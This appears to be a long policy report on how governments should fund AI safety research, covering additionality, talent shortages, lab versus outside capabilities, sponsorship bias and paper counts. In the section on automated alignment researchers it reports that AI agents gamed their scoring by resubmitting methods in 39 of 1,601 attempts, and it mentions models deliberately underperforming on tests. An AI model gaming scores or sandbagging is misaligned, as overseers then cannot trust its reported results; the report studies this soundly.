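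The same shortage leaves gaps for a public funder to fill. A team that needs £200,000 may take nearly as long to assess as one that needs £20m, so a foundation with too few staff will tend to make large grants to groups it knows. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing some good proposals. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026), an appeal to people who might start new organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

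Other groups cannot get the new money or will not take it. METR told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. As more of the field's money comes from people at the labs, such a group has fewer possible donors. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, doubts that much of the Anthropic money will reach critics such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. A research fund would not normally pay for campaigning, but a research group whose results could damage a lab's sales may also struggle to raise money from donors who own shares in that lab.

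Whether public money crowds out a gift depends on whether a donor was about to pay, and a group's size is weak evidence of that. A government can investigate this more easily for a safety group than for a company. It can ask the group which foundations it has approached and what they answered, then check with the foundations, since a few of them provide most of the money. This can still mislead, because a foundation that knows the government fills funding gaps may leave some for it to fill.

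### When researchers are scarce

Extra money leads to extra research only if somebody is available to do it. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who cost £200,000 a year each, or £200m in total. Another £20m would pay for 100 more at that price. But if suitable candidates are scarce and employers bid the cost of each researcher up to £210,000, the £220m pays for only 1,048, and about half of the new money goes to people who were already doing the work. Spending would still rise by the full £20m, so additionality measured in spending would be one, but the field would gain only about half the extra research that £20m would have bought at the original price.

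There are signs of such a shortage in AI safety. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. Resolution pays much more than non-profits and universities usually do, and the condition on its last $52m suggests that its funder was unsure how fast it could hire. It grew to nearly 30 people within a few months, but partly by merging with another research group, Timaeus, and a merger doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

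Higher pay can still increase research if it attracts people from outside the field. Coefficient Giving has approved $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A mathematician who would otherwise have worked on number theory is a clear gain for the field, but somebody who leaves a lab's safety team for a non-profit adds only the difference between what they achieve in the two places. Public grants that help small groups pay more could also make it harder for governments to keep staff at their own AI safety institutes, which Berger told Smith is already a problem.

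Employers may be partly causing the shortage themselves. Groups with few senior people have little time to train newcomers, so they hire only people who need no training and turn away capable applicants who do. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a commenter who had worked in regulated finance argued that employers there accept that some hires will be bad, and that leaving a post empty is the bigger risk. If that also applies to AI safety, paying for supervisors and training could help more than raising salaries again.

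None of this evidence is strong. It is mostly statements by organisations that are recruiting, without figures on how many posts stay empty or how much pay has risen. The limit also applies more to people than to computing, which a group can buy as soon as it has the money.

### When a lab moves its own money

If a lab moves the safety money it saves into making models more capable, and more capable models increase the risk, the formula for the value of a grant needs another term:

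value per public pound = additionality × usefulness − m × h

Here m is the amount the lab moves into capability research for each pound of public money, and h is the harm done by each pound it moves, measured in the same units as usefulness. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Government grant for safety research | £10m |
| The lab's own money that the grant replaces | £8m |
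| Extra safety research | £2m, so additionality is 0.2 |
| Part of the £8m that the lab moves to capability research | £6m, so m is 0.6 |
| Usefulness of each extra pound of safety research | 1 |
| Harm from each pound moved | 0.1 |
| Value per public pound | 0.2 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 |

Without the harm from the diverted money, the grant's value would be 0.2, so that harm reduces its value by 30 per cent. The grant would do more harm than good if each pound of capability research did more than a third as much harm as a pound of safety research did good.

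The harm is probably far below that level. Labs already spend so much on capabilities that another pound is unlikely to change much, while safety research has less funding. If more capable AI does more good than harm, as many people expect, h is negative and the diverted money is a benefit.

A rich lab also probably would not move the money it saved into training. Anthropic has so much cash that saving £8m on safety would not let it train a model it could not already afford. The £8m would more likely stay in the bank, so the grant would still buy little extra safety research, but it would not speed up anything dangerous. Diversion becomes more likely if the government provides something the lab cannot easily buy. For example, a lab that gets scarce public computing time for safety work can use its own chips for training.

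The company studies are inconclusive. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo did not trace how very large firms used the money they saved, so the argument that these firms divert it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than observed behaviour.

Requiring the lab to spend the grant on safety would not solve the problem, because the lab in the example already spends all £10m on safety and withdraws £8m of its own from safety work. The contract would also have to prevent the lab from cutting the safety budget it had planned. Additionality would then rise to one, m would fall to zero and the value of the grant would rise from 0.14 to 1.

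Such a contract is hard to write for a fast-growing company. Suppose a lab spent £100m on safety last year and planned to spend £200m this year. If the contract forbids it to spend less than last year, it can take a £10m grant, cut its own planned spending to £190m and still comply. Setting the minimum as a share of all research spending would work better, but an auditor would have to decide which projects count as safety, and the lab could relabel projects to reach the minimum. A lab with Anthropic's income might also refuse to open its accounts for a £10m grant.

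A government can avoid auditing a lab's whole budget by paying for a specific piece of work, such as an experiment the lab has declined to run, and requiring the lab to publish the result. The government can then check whether it got what it paid for, but it still has to judge whether the lab declined only in the hope of a grant. The risk of diversion is therefore mainly an argument against general safety grants to labs, and a much weaker one against buying particular results from them.

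### Which findings transfer

| Finding about companies | Does it apply to safety research? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large, rich recipients do less extra research per public pound | Yes, but the size of the effect is unknown | Frontier labs have far more cash than the firms in the studies |
| Part of a grant can go into higher pay | Probably | Experienced safety researchers seem to be scarce |
| Small recipients do more extra research per public pound | Weakly | It depends on whether a donor would have paid |
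| A first grant helps a small recipient to raise private money | Weakly | Donors want the same results as the government, so they may give less instead |
| Results grow more slowly than the size of the grant | Weakly | Limits on hiring point the same way, but the studies counted papers and patents |
| Own research spending peaks at a particular size of subsidy | No | The amounts come from Spanish manufacturers and were unreliable even for them |
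| Young and fast-growing firms give the highest return | No | The return is economic growth, which may come from more capable AI |
| Research in busy fields benefits others more than research in niches | No, as measured | The measure relies on patents, which safety groups seldom seek |

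## What can frontier labs do that outside groups cannot, and the reverse?

Studies of companies are little help in judging whose safety research is most useful, so a funder has to look at what labs and outside groups can each do. Only labs can study the most capable models before release, look inside them freely and change their training. Outside groups can publish results that would hurt a lab's sales and work on problems that no lab has a reason to pay for. A lot of safety research needs neither a lab's access nor an outside group's independence, and for that work the funder mainly has to ask who would do it without a grant.

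### What labs have

A lab's staff can experiment on models that nobody else has. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. The researchers took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training, and used a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write training data meant to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. This system tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had the full alignment training. The system picked its solutions by their scores in this kind of audit, so the 65 per cent probably overstates how well the best one works.

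An outside group could not have run this experiment, because it would not have had access to the half-trained model. A lab can also put a method that works directly into its next product, while an outside group has to persuade a lab to adopt it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses white-box access, or access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. On open models, this has proved the most useful kind of access for finding harmful behaviour and for catching models that deliberately do badly in tests. But as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

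*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, names two other strengths of companies: their data on how people use AI at a large scale, and their researchers. Companies also have far more computing power than outside groups. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leading labs together probably used less than half. Others can still rent some, but a small group can afford only a tiny part of what a lab uses.

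How much these advantages matter depends on the research. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make some of it possible outside labs.

| Kind of research | What it needs most | Can an outside group do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a frontier model is trained | The partly trained model and a lot of computing | No |
| Studying the internals of a closed frontier model | White-box access | Only if the lab agrees, which is rare |
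| Testing a model before its release | The unreleased model | Only if the lab agrees |
| Studying how people misuse a product | Records of its use | Only with the lab's data |
| Testing a released model through its ordinary interface | Money for access | Yes |
| Interpretability and training methods on open-weight models | Rented chips | Yes |
| Alignment theory | Researchers' time | Yes |

The first four rows are not enough to justify a grant to a lab. The only organisation that can run an experiment may be planning to run it even without a grant. Opening a model to outsiders also costs a lab little money, so a government could instead press the lab for access and pay an outside group to do the work.

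Work on open-weight models is also limited, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a frontier one. Experienced staff are useful for every kind of research in the table and can move between employers, but the unreleased models stay in the lab.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues' main experiment, unlike the one on the half-trained model, needed no special access. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for ways to correct ten common failures in small open-weight models. These failures include deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and falling for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request).

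For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier work and the other four's results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing how it performed. After an automated check of the code, the researcher trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five standard tests (benchmarks). The rules banned training on benchmark data and copying answers from a stronger model.

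The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent closes half the gap to 100 per cent. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 70 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scores zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

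The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. The gains mostly held up in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, though even the largest of these was much smaller than a frontier model.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same task. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, within an average of 6.4 hours.

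According to the paper, this is not a direct comparison. The human participants couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 tested methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities, so any automated method with a positive score would have won. The participants also may not have been the field's strongest researchers. The experiment shows that automated researchers can search quickly through many methods, but not that they have better ideas than people.

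In a further test that is more informative about ideas, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the automated researchers choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. But the automated researchers in both groups had read the same published research, so human ideas still helped them all.

The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The cheating did not affect the reported methods, but according to the paper, a system that tried harder to avoid detection could be a bigger problem.

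### Agents on open-ended questions

All of this depends on having a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without one. They gave an AI agent the main questions from two unpublished papers, so that it could not look up the answers, and asked an author of each paper to review its attempt. One question, from a team that included researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personality a model adopts. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it learned from.

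The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and rented chips. They did nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers liked their surveys of earlier work. But both reviewers clearly rejected the papers, with scores of two and one out of six.

The agents gave up good ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

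Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. The study is reasonable evidence about mid-2026 models, but models change quickly, and the team plans to test newer ones.

### Do rich organisations gain most from automation?

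Automation should help small teams catch up in research that has a clear score and short experiments. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours costs $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 hours of chip time, which adds $300 at an assumed $4 an hour. The total, about $1,260, is close to the $1,200 cost of one person for eight hours. It leaves out the work of building the system and the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues have published both, so a team of two could use them.

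Longer experiments shift the advantage back to rich organisations. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. If each trial needed eight chips for two days instead of one chip for half an hour, the chip time for 150 trials would cost about $230,000 instead of $300. Labs can also use their newest models for research before anyone else. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this could lead to systems that design their own successors "given enough compute". If safety research were also increasingly handed to AI, the organisations with the most computing power would lead it.

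More money might not have helped the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test do open-ended research. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They lacked judgement about which experiments were worth running and when to start again. A small group with good judgement could therefore gain a lot from automation, because agents can now do much of the engineering that it would otherwise have to hire people to do.

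Automation also makes good benchmarks more valuable, since automated researchers can work only on failures that somebody has found a way to measure. Outside groups can build many of these benchmarks, and once they publish one, every lab can use it.

### Moving a lab's own computing into safety

A lab could do much more safety research by giving it a larger share of the lab's existing computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine where that share should come from. In the model, a lab divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but it can take only a limited amount of service away from customers and can't delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

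| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial split of computing | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers |
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts | 18 months |
| Growth of computing | Doubles every six months |
| Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | 75%, or 25% in a second version |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% of what they would get in those 18 months |

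The timing and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the initial split. The danger at any time is:

danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of having a model of a given capability around for a month, k is the risk of each step to a more capable model, and S is the safety knowledge gained so far. Every increase of about 0.7 in S halves all later danger. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share s:

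speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%)

Almost tripling safety's share of computing, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, therefore makes learning only 36 per cent faster. When the extra computing is taken from customers, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

Gan has five main findings:

- **Who should pay.** Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that the lab will no longer need once its research is finished. If customers could use that computing immediately, the wait is expensive and the extra safety computing should come from them. If they couldn't, capability research should give up some of its share too.
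- **What changes the answer.** It depends on how much a cut delays progress, how much safety research gains from more computing, and how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If capability research uses more than 64 per cent of computing, for example, it should pay in either case.
- **Larger cuts.** The more service customers give up, the more each further cut hurts them, so more of the computing should come from capability research.
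- **Timing.** Early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger. Giving safety over a third of computing at first and less later lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent, for the same loss of service.
- **Uncertainty.** A regulator that fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety research also makes AI more capable.

Gan applies the model to Anthropic's share prospectus, which implies that at least 73 per cent of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers. That is above the 64 per cent, so Gan concludes that capability research should pay. However, the 73 per cent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

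The percentages follow from assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. The model also has only one lab, which has no aims of its own and obeys the regulator, while a real lab would have good reason to relabel its projects. Anthropic estimates that safety got about 6 per cent of its research computing, but that figure covers a single week and relies on rough labels.

Still, persuading or requiring a lab to move one per cent of its computing to safety would probably add more research than any grant the AI Security Institute could afford to give it. Gan cites a figure of $5.56bn for Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, one per cent would come to about $220m a year, nearly three times the institute's planned annual budget.

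### What outside groups can offer

A lab may lose customers if it publishes a serious flaw in its own product, a risk that outside groups don't face. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a fund that supports researchers outside the labs, adds that companies have a reason to favour solutions that benefit them financially, and that outsiders may find it easier to disagree with them. The fund benefits from this argument, but the incentives are real. Labs do publish some unflattering results, including the cheating by Anthropic's automated researchers, but they choose which ones to publish.

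The fund also lists topics that labs neglect: interpretability on small models, alignment theory and making models resistant to deliberate attacks. It says labs do little to train newcomers. Such lists go out of date quickly. One goal of Anthropic's automated researchers was protection against jailbreaks and other attacks, so a funder should check what labs are working on now before paying outsiders to study a topic that labs may no longer neglect.

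Outside groups can also check what labs say about themselves. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that one of its models had helped train a smaller one and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this claim is missing from OpenAI's 81-page system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. Their own experiment, run without special access to the models, gives the public independent evidence about the limits of agents that are good at engineering. It does not refute OpenAI's claim, since such agents could well save weeks of work.

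Outsiders can do these checks only where they can get the evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data researchers need to study their products, even though the results could lead to regulation of those companies.

### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on whether it matters who pays for research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that this is because most reports of clinical trials name their funders, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

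Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funder. A ratio above one in the table means the outcome was more common in company-funded studies.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the treatment's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
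| Results on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

The evidence on effectiveness is of moderate quality, but the evidence on harms is too weak to support any conclusion. The usual checks of a study's methods did not explain the differences, and company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment. A careful reader could therefore miss the bias, because it can come from decisions that look reasonable on paper, such as which rival treatment to compare against.

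The pattern also appears in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by companies and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

A ratio of 1.27 can matter a great deal in safety testing, though it may sound small. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous (an invented figure), and that a company's own test passes 1.27 times as many models as an independent test.

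| | Independent test | Company's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 90% | 95% |
| Dangerous models that pass | 20% | 45% |
| All models that pass | 55% | 70% |
| Passing models that are dangerous | 18% | 32% |

The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing nearly doubles.

The medical evidence applies best to this kind of test, where a company judges a product it wants to sell, and less well to research on methods. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about the effect of company funding on basic science. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments with statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in those without company funding. Company-funded studies still reached conclusions favouring the drug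 more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for the others, although chance could just about explain that gap.

One possible reason is that a company loses money if it takes a useless drug into human trials, so it wants accurate results early. A lab similarly needs to know which safety methods work before it relies on them. A funder should therefore worry more about a lab's evaluation of its own finished model than about its research on a new interpretability technique.

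The direction of the bias is also less clear in AI. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective, but a lab may sometimes benefit from a frightening result, for example if it makes the model look powerful or supports rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### How independent are outside groups?

Many outside groups depend on the labs too. They may need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, free credits to use its products, or its staff as co-authors. Their researchers may also want to work there, and the fund's appeal for independent research mentions past grant recipients who went on to work with or for major labs. Researchers in that position may soften their conclusions even if no one asks them to.

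Labs also pay for some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10m fund for safety research, which, according to the appeal, focused on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is one of the backers of the British government's Alignment Project. Its page of voluntary commitments says it keeps open channels with the research community and pays outsiders who find security flaws. Its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on selecting external reviewers and on their access. These are useful promises, but a reviewer who relies on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

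Groups that take no money from labs often rely on one foundation instead. Resolution's only funder, for example, is Coefficient Giving, and the group has little reason to point out anything that funder overlooks. Public money may be worth more in such cases than its additionality suggests. A grant that replaces part of a foundation's support funds little extra research, but it gives the group a second funder and makes it easier to disagree with the first.

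## What do counts of papers and citations show about who produces safety research?

Who appears to produce the most safety research depends heavily on how papers and citations are counted. In one dataset, either a fellowship programme or Google DeepMind can come first, depending on who gets credit for joint papers. The firmest finding is that most safety papers at the leading conferences now come from people with no visible link to the best-known safety organisations or their donors. There seems to be no reliable estimate of output per pound or per researcher.

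### Four choices in every count

A count of safety papers can favour some organisations over others depending on where the researcher looks, which papers they classify as safety research, which organisation they credit, and whether they give more weight to highly cited papers.

| Decision | Can favour large organisations | Can favour small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Only major conferences and journals | Preprints, reports and blog posts too |
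| What counts as safety | Anything that makes AI more reliable | Only work aimed at severe risks |
| Who gets the credit | Every organisation named on the paper | Only the organisation that led it |
| How much a paper counts | By its citations | All papers equally |

An early count, the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, shows how this happens. It covered 2016 to 2020, and its compilers wanted to help donors compare organisations working on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They found papers mainly by asking safety organisations for lists and by reading review articles. A researcher objected that they had included a paper with co-authors at DeepMind but left out another from the same year by the same first author. The missing paper had four times as many citations but no DeepMind co-author.

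The compilers replied that their method favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer their emails. But a doctoral student outside these organisations has nobody to send in a list for them, so the method could easily miss the researchers to whom a small grant matters most.

They added the missing paper but expected to drop it later, because somebody would probably have written it even without concern about transformative AI. Testing whether a paper would have been written anyway is similar to testing for additionality, and just as hard. The researcher worried that people who try to judge why a paper was written end up relying on the name of the organisation behind it.

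### Safety papers at three conferences

The most detailed recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, from 2026. It covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main conferences on machine learning (ML). It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

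| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers should not affect the 2026 share much, because safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

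The study gives no error rate for the classifier, but the table limits how many papers it could have wrongly included. In 2019 the model marked only nine of 2,701 papers as safety research, so it wrongly included at most 0.33 per cent of that year's papers. If that limit held in every year, at most about 180 papers were wrongly included over the whole period, or 8 per cent of those marked as safety research. The true number could be higher, because many more of the recent papers are about language models and are harder to tell apart from safety research. The model may also have missed safety papers. If it missed nine in 2019 and none in 2026, safety's share still grew about 12-fold, rather than 25-fold.

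### Leading a paper or appearing on it

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the study's authors searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match. They ranked organisations in two ways, which gave these leaders:

| By leading organisation | By any affiliation |
|---|---|
| MATS: 48 papers | Google DeepMind: 107 papers |
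| Mila: 46 papers | OpenAI: 74 papers |
| Google DeepMind: 42 papers | Anthropic: 51 papers |

MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and Mila is a large academic institute in Montreal. Google DeepMind's total falls from 107 papers to 42 when only the leading organisation on each paper counts, so its staff contributed to about three fifths of its papers without leading them.

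The rules for deciding which organisation led a paper favour organisations outside industry. A company counts as the leader only if its own staff led the paper, while a fellowship programme can get the credit even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The rules are also deliberately lenient with non-companies, so Mila gets credit for some papers its members only co-wrote or mentored.

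To see how much the rules differ, suppose a MATS fellow leads a paper with two university researchers and one person from Google DeepMind.

| Rule | MATS | University | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares for each organisation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shares by number of authors | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

None of these rules shows whether the paper would have existed without a given organisation. If the person from Google DeepMind had the idea and supervised the fellow, the paper may have depended on the lab, even though two of the rules give the lab only a third or a quarter of the credit and another gives it none.

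Neither ranking shows much about small independent groups, because Mila is a large organisation and a mentor at a lab may have contributed a lot to a MATS fellow's paper.

The authors retrieved the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026. Only 150 of these, or 16 per cent, were backed by a tracked safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The authors estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 per cent.

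About five in six of the 2026 papers therefore came from elsewhere. Many of their authors presumably work at universities, but large companies that are not on the list may have written some of them, so the figure does not show that small organisations are responsible for the growth. A government that invited only well-known safety organisations to apply for grants would still miss most of the people who write these papers. However, these researchers took up safety without visible support from the usual donors, so some of them would probably continue without a public grant.

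### Weighting by citations

Frontier labs usually rank higher when papers are weighted by citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability, and divided the credit for each paper by number of authors. The table shows some of the results for generative AI research as a whole.

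| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies together | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies received 50 per cent more citations. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind published more papers than any of the universities. Even after Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent.

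Earlier work on AI research as a whole found a similar pattern. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one analysis found especially high impact on several citation measures for papers by company researchers alone, while joint papers by companies and universities were more likely to produce novel and important knowledge.

The labs' papers may be cited more because they are better, but other explanations are also plausible. A paper about a famous model attracts readers because of the model. A paper on a training method can collect thousands of citations from people who use the method to build products, whether or not it makes AI safer. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* warns that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

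A few papers can also account for much of an organisation's citation total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack a paper on training models to follow instructions, which was written entirely by OpenAI staff and had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. A funder should not rank organisations by citation totals, because one missing paper can change them this much.

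The comparison is also of little use for choosing between small and large recipients, because every organisation in it is large. A three-person university team appears in the data only as part of Carnegie Mellon or Stanford, and independent non-profits do not appear separately.

### Why the totals differ so much

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, put the number of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The conference study found only 215 for 2019 to 2023.

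Part of the reason is the definition. ETO counts research that aims to make AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on cars that fail to recognise pedestrians in snow, as well as work on explainability and bias. The conference study puts explainability and fairness in classes separate from safety, although it counts interpretability, which is closely related to explainability, as safety research. ETO chose a broad definition to include most of what people might mean by AI safety.

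But the number of papers searched matters much more than the definition. If 45,000 articles are 2 per cent of AI research, ETO searched about 2.25 million articles. The three conferences accepted 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, about a hundredth as many, and just under 1 per cent of them were on safety. ETO found about 200 times as many safety papers because it searched about 100 times as many papers and about twice the share were on safety. The wider search probably also affected the share, since journals in other fields publish different kinds of work.

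ETO staff labelled articles by hand, and a computer model learned to imitate their labels. The search is so large that if the model wrongly marked just one in 200 of the articles that aren't about safety, it would add about 11,000 to the count. ETO acknowledges that some of the articles it counts are false positives and calls its figures estimates.

Counting only highly cited articles does not always favour companies, at least under a definition this broad. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, it moved Google up to first place. In the later edition, Google led by number of articles, but Carnegie Mellon overtook it when only highly cited ones counted.

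### How much of the labs' published research is about safety?

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, looked at the share of safety work in three labs' publications. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model classify each by its title. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but clearly fell at Anthropic.

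The result for Anthropic is doubtful because Finke had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. A reader pointed this out, and Finke agreed that he would need to add those posts. The three labs are also hard to compare, because a short post on a company's front page and a paper in an index can take very different amounts of work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share of its output.

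Safety's share of a lab's publications can overstate its share of the lab's research, because labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, of which ten are on safety. It publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others, so safety makes up 40 per cent of its publications but only 10 per cent of its projects. If it publishes only four of the other projects the next year, safety's share of its publications rises to 67 per cent, although the lab is doing no more safety research.

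The same problem affects the finding by Strauss and colleagues that safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The labs seem to have become more secretive, possibly for competitive reasons. In the same data, their publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

Published work is a better guide to the topics that labs leave to others. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to misinformation, and found 53 university papers and eight company papers. Universities therefore wrote more than six times as many papers as companies on this topic, compared with just over twice as many on generative AI as a whole. Labs may study misinformation without publishing the results, but then outsiders cannot use them.

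### What the counts leave out

Counts of conference papers miss much of the work of independent groups, which often publish reports and blog posts instead. University researchers need conference papers for their careers, but a non-profit that answers to a donor may see little point in spending months on peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, they had to add preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. This method can still miss a new group outside those 35.

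Leaving out blog posts can reverse a trend. In the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, the number of technical safety papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When the compilers included blog posts and similar material, the number of technical items rose between those years, but they did not trust their coverage of blog posts enough to draw a conclusion from the rise.

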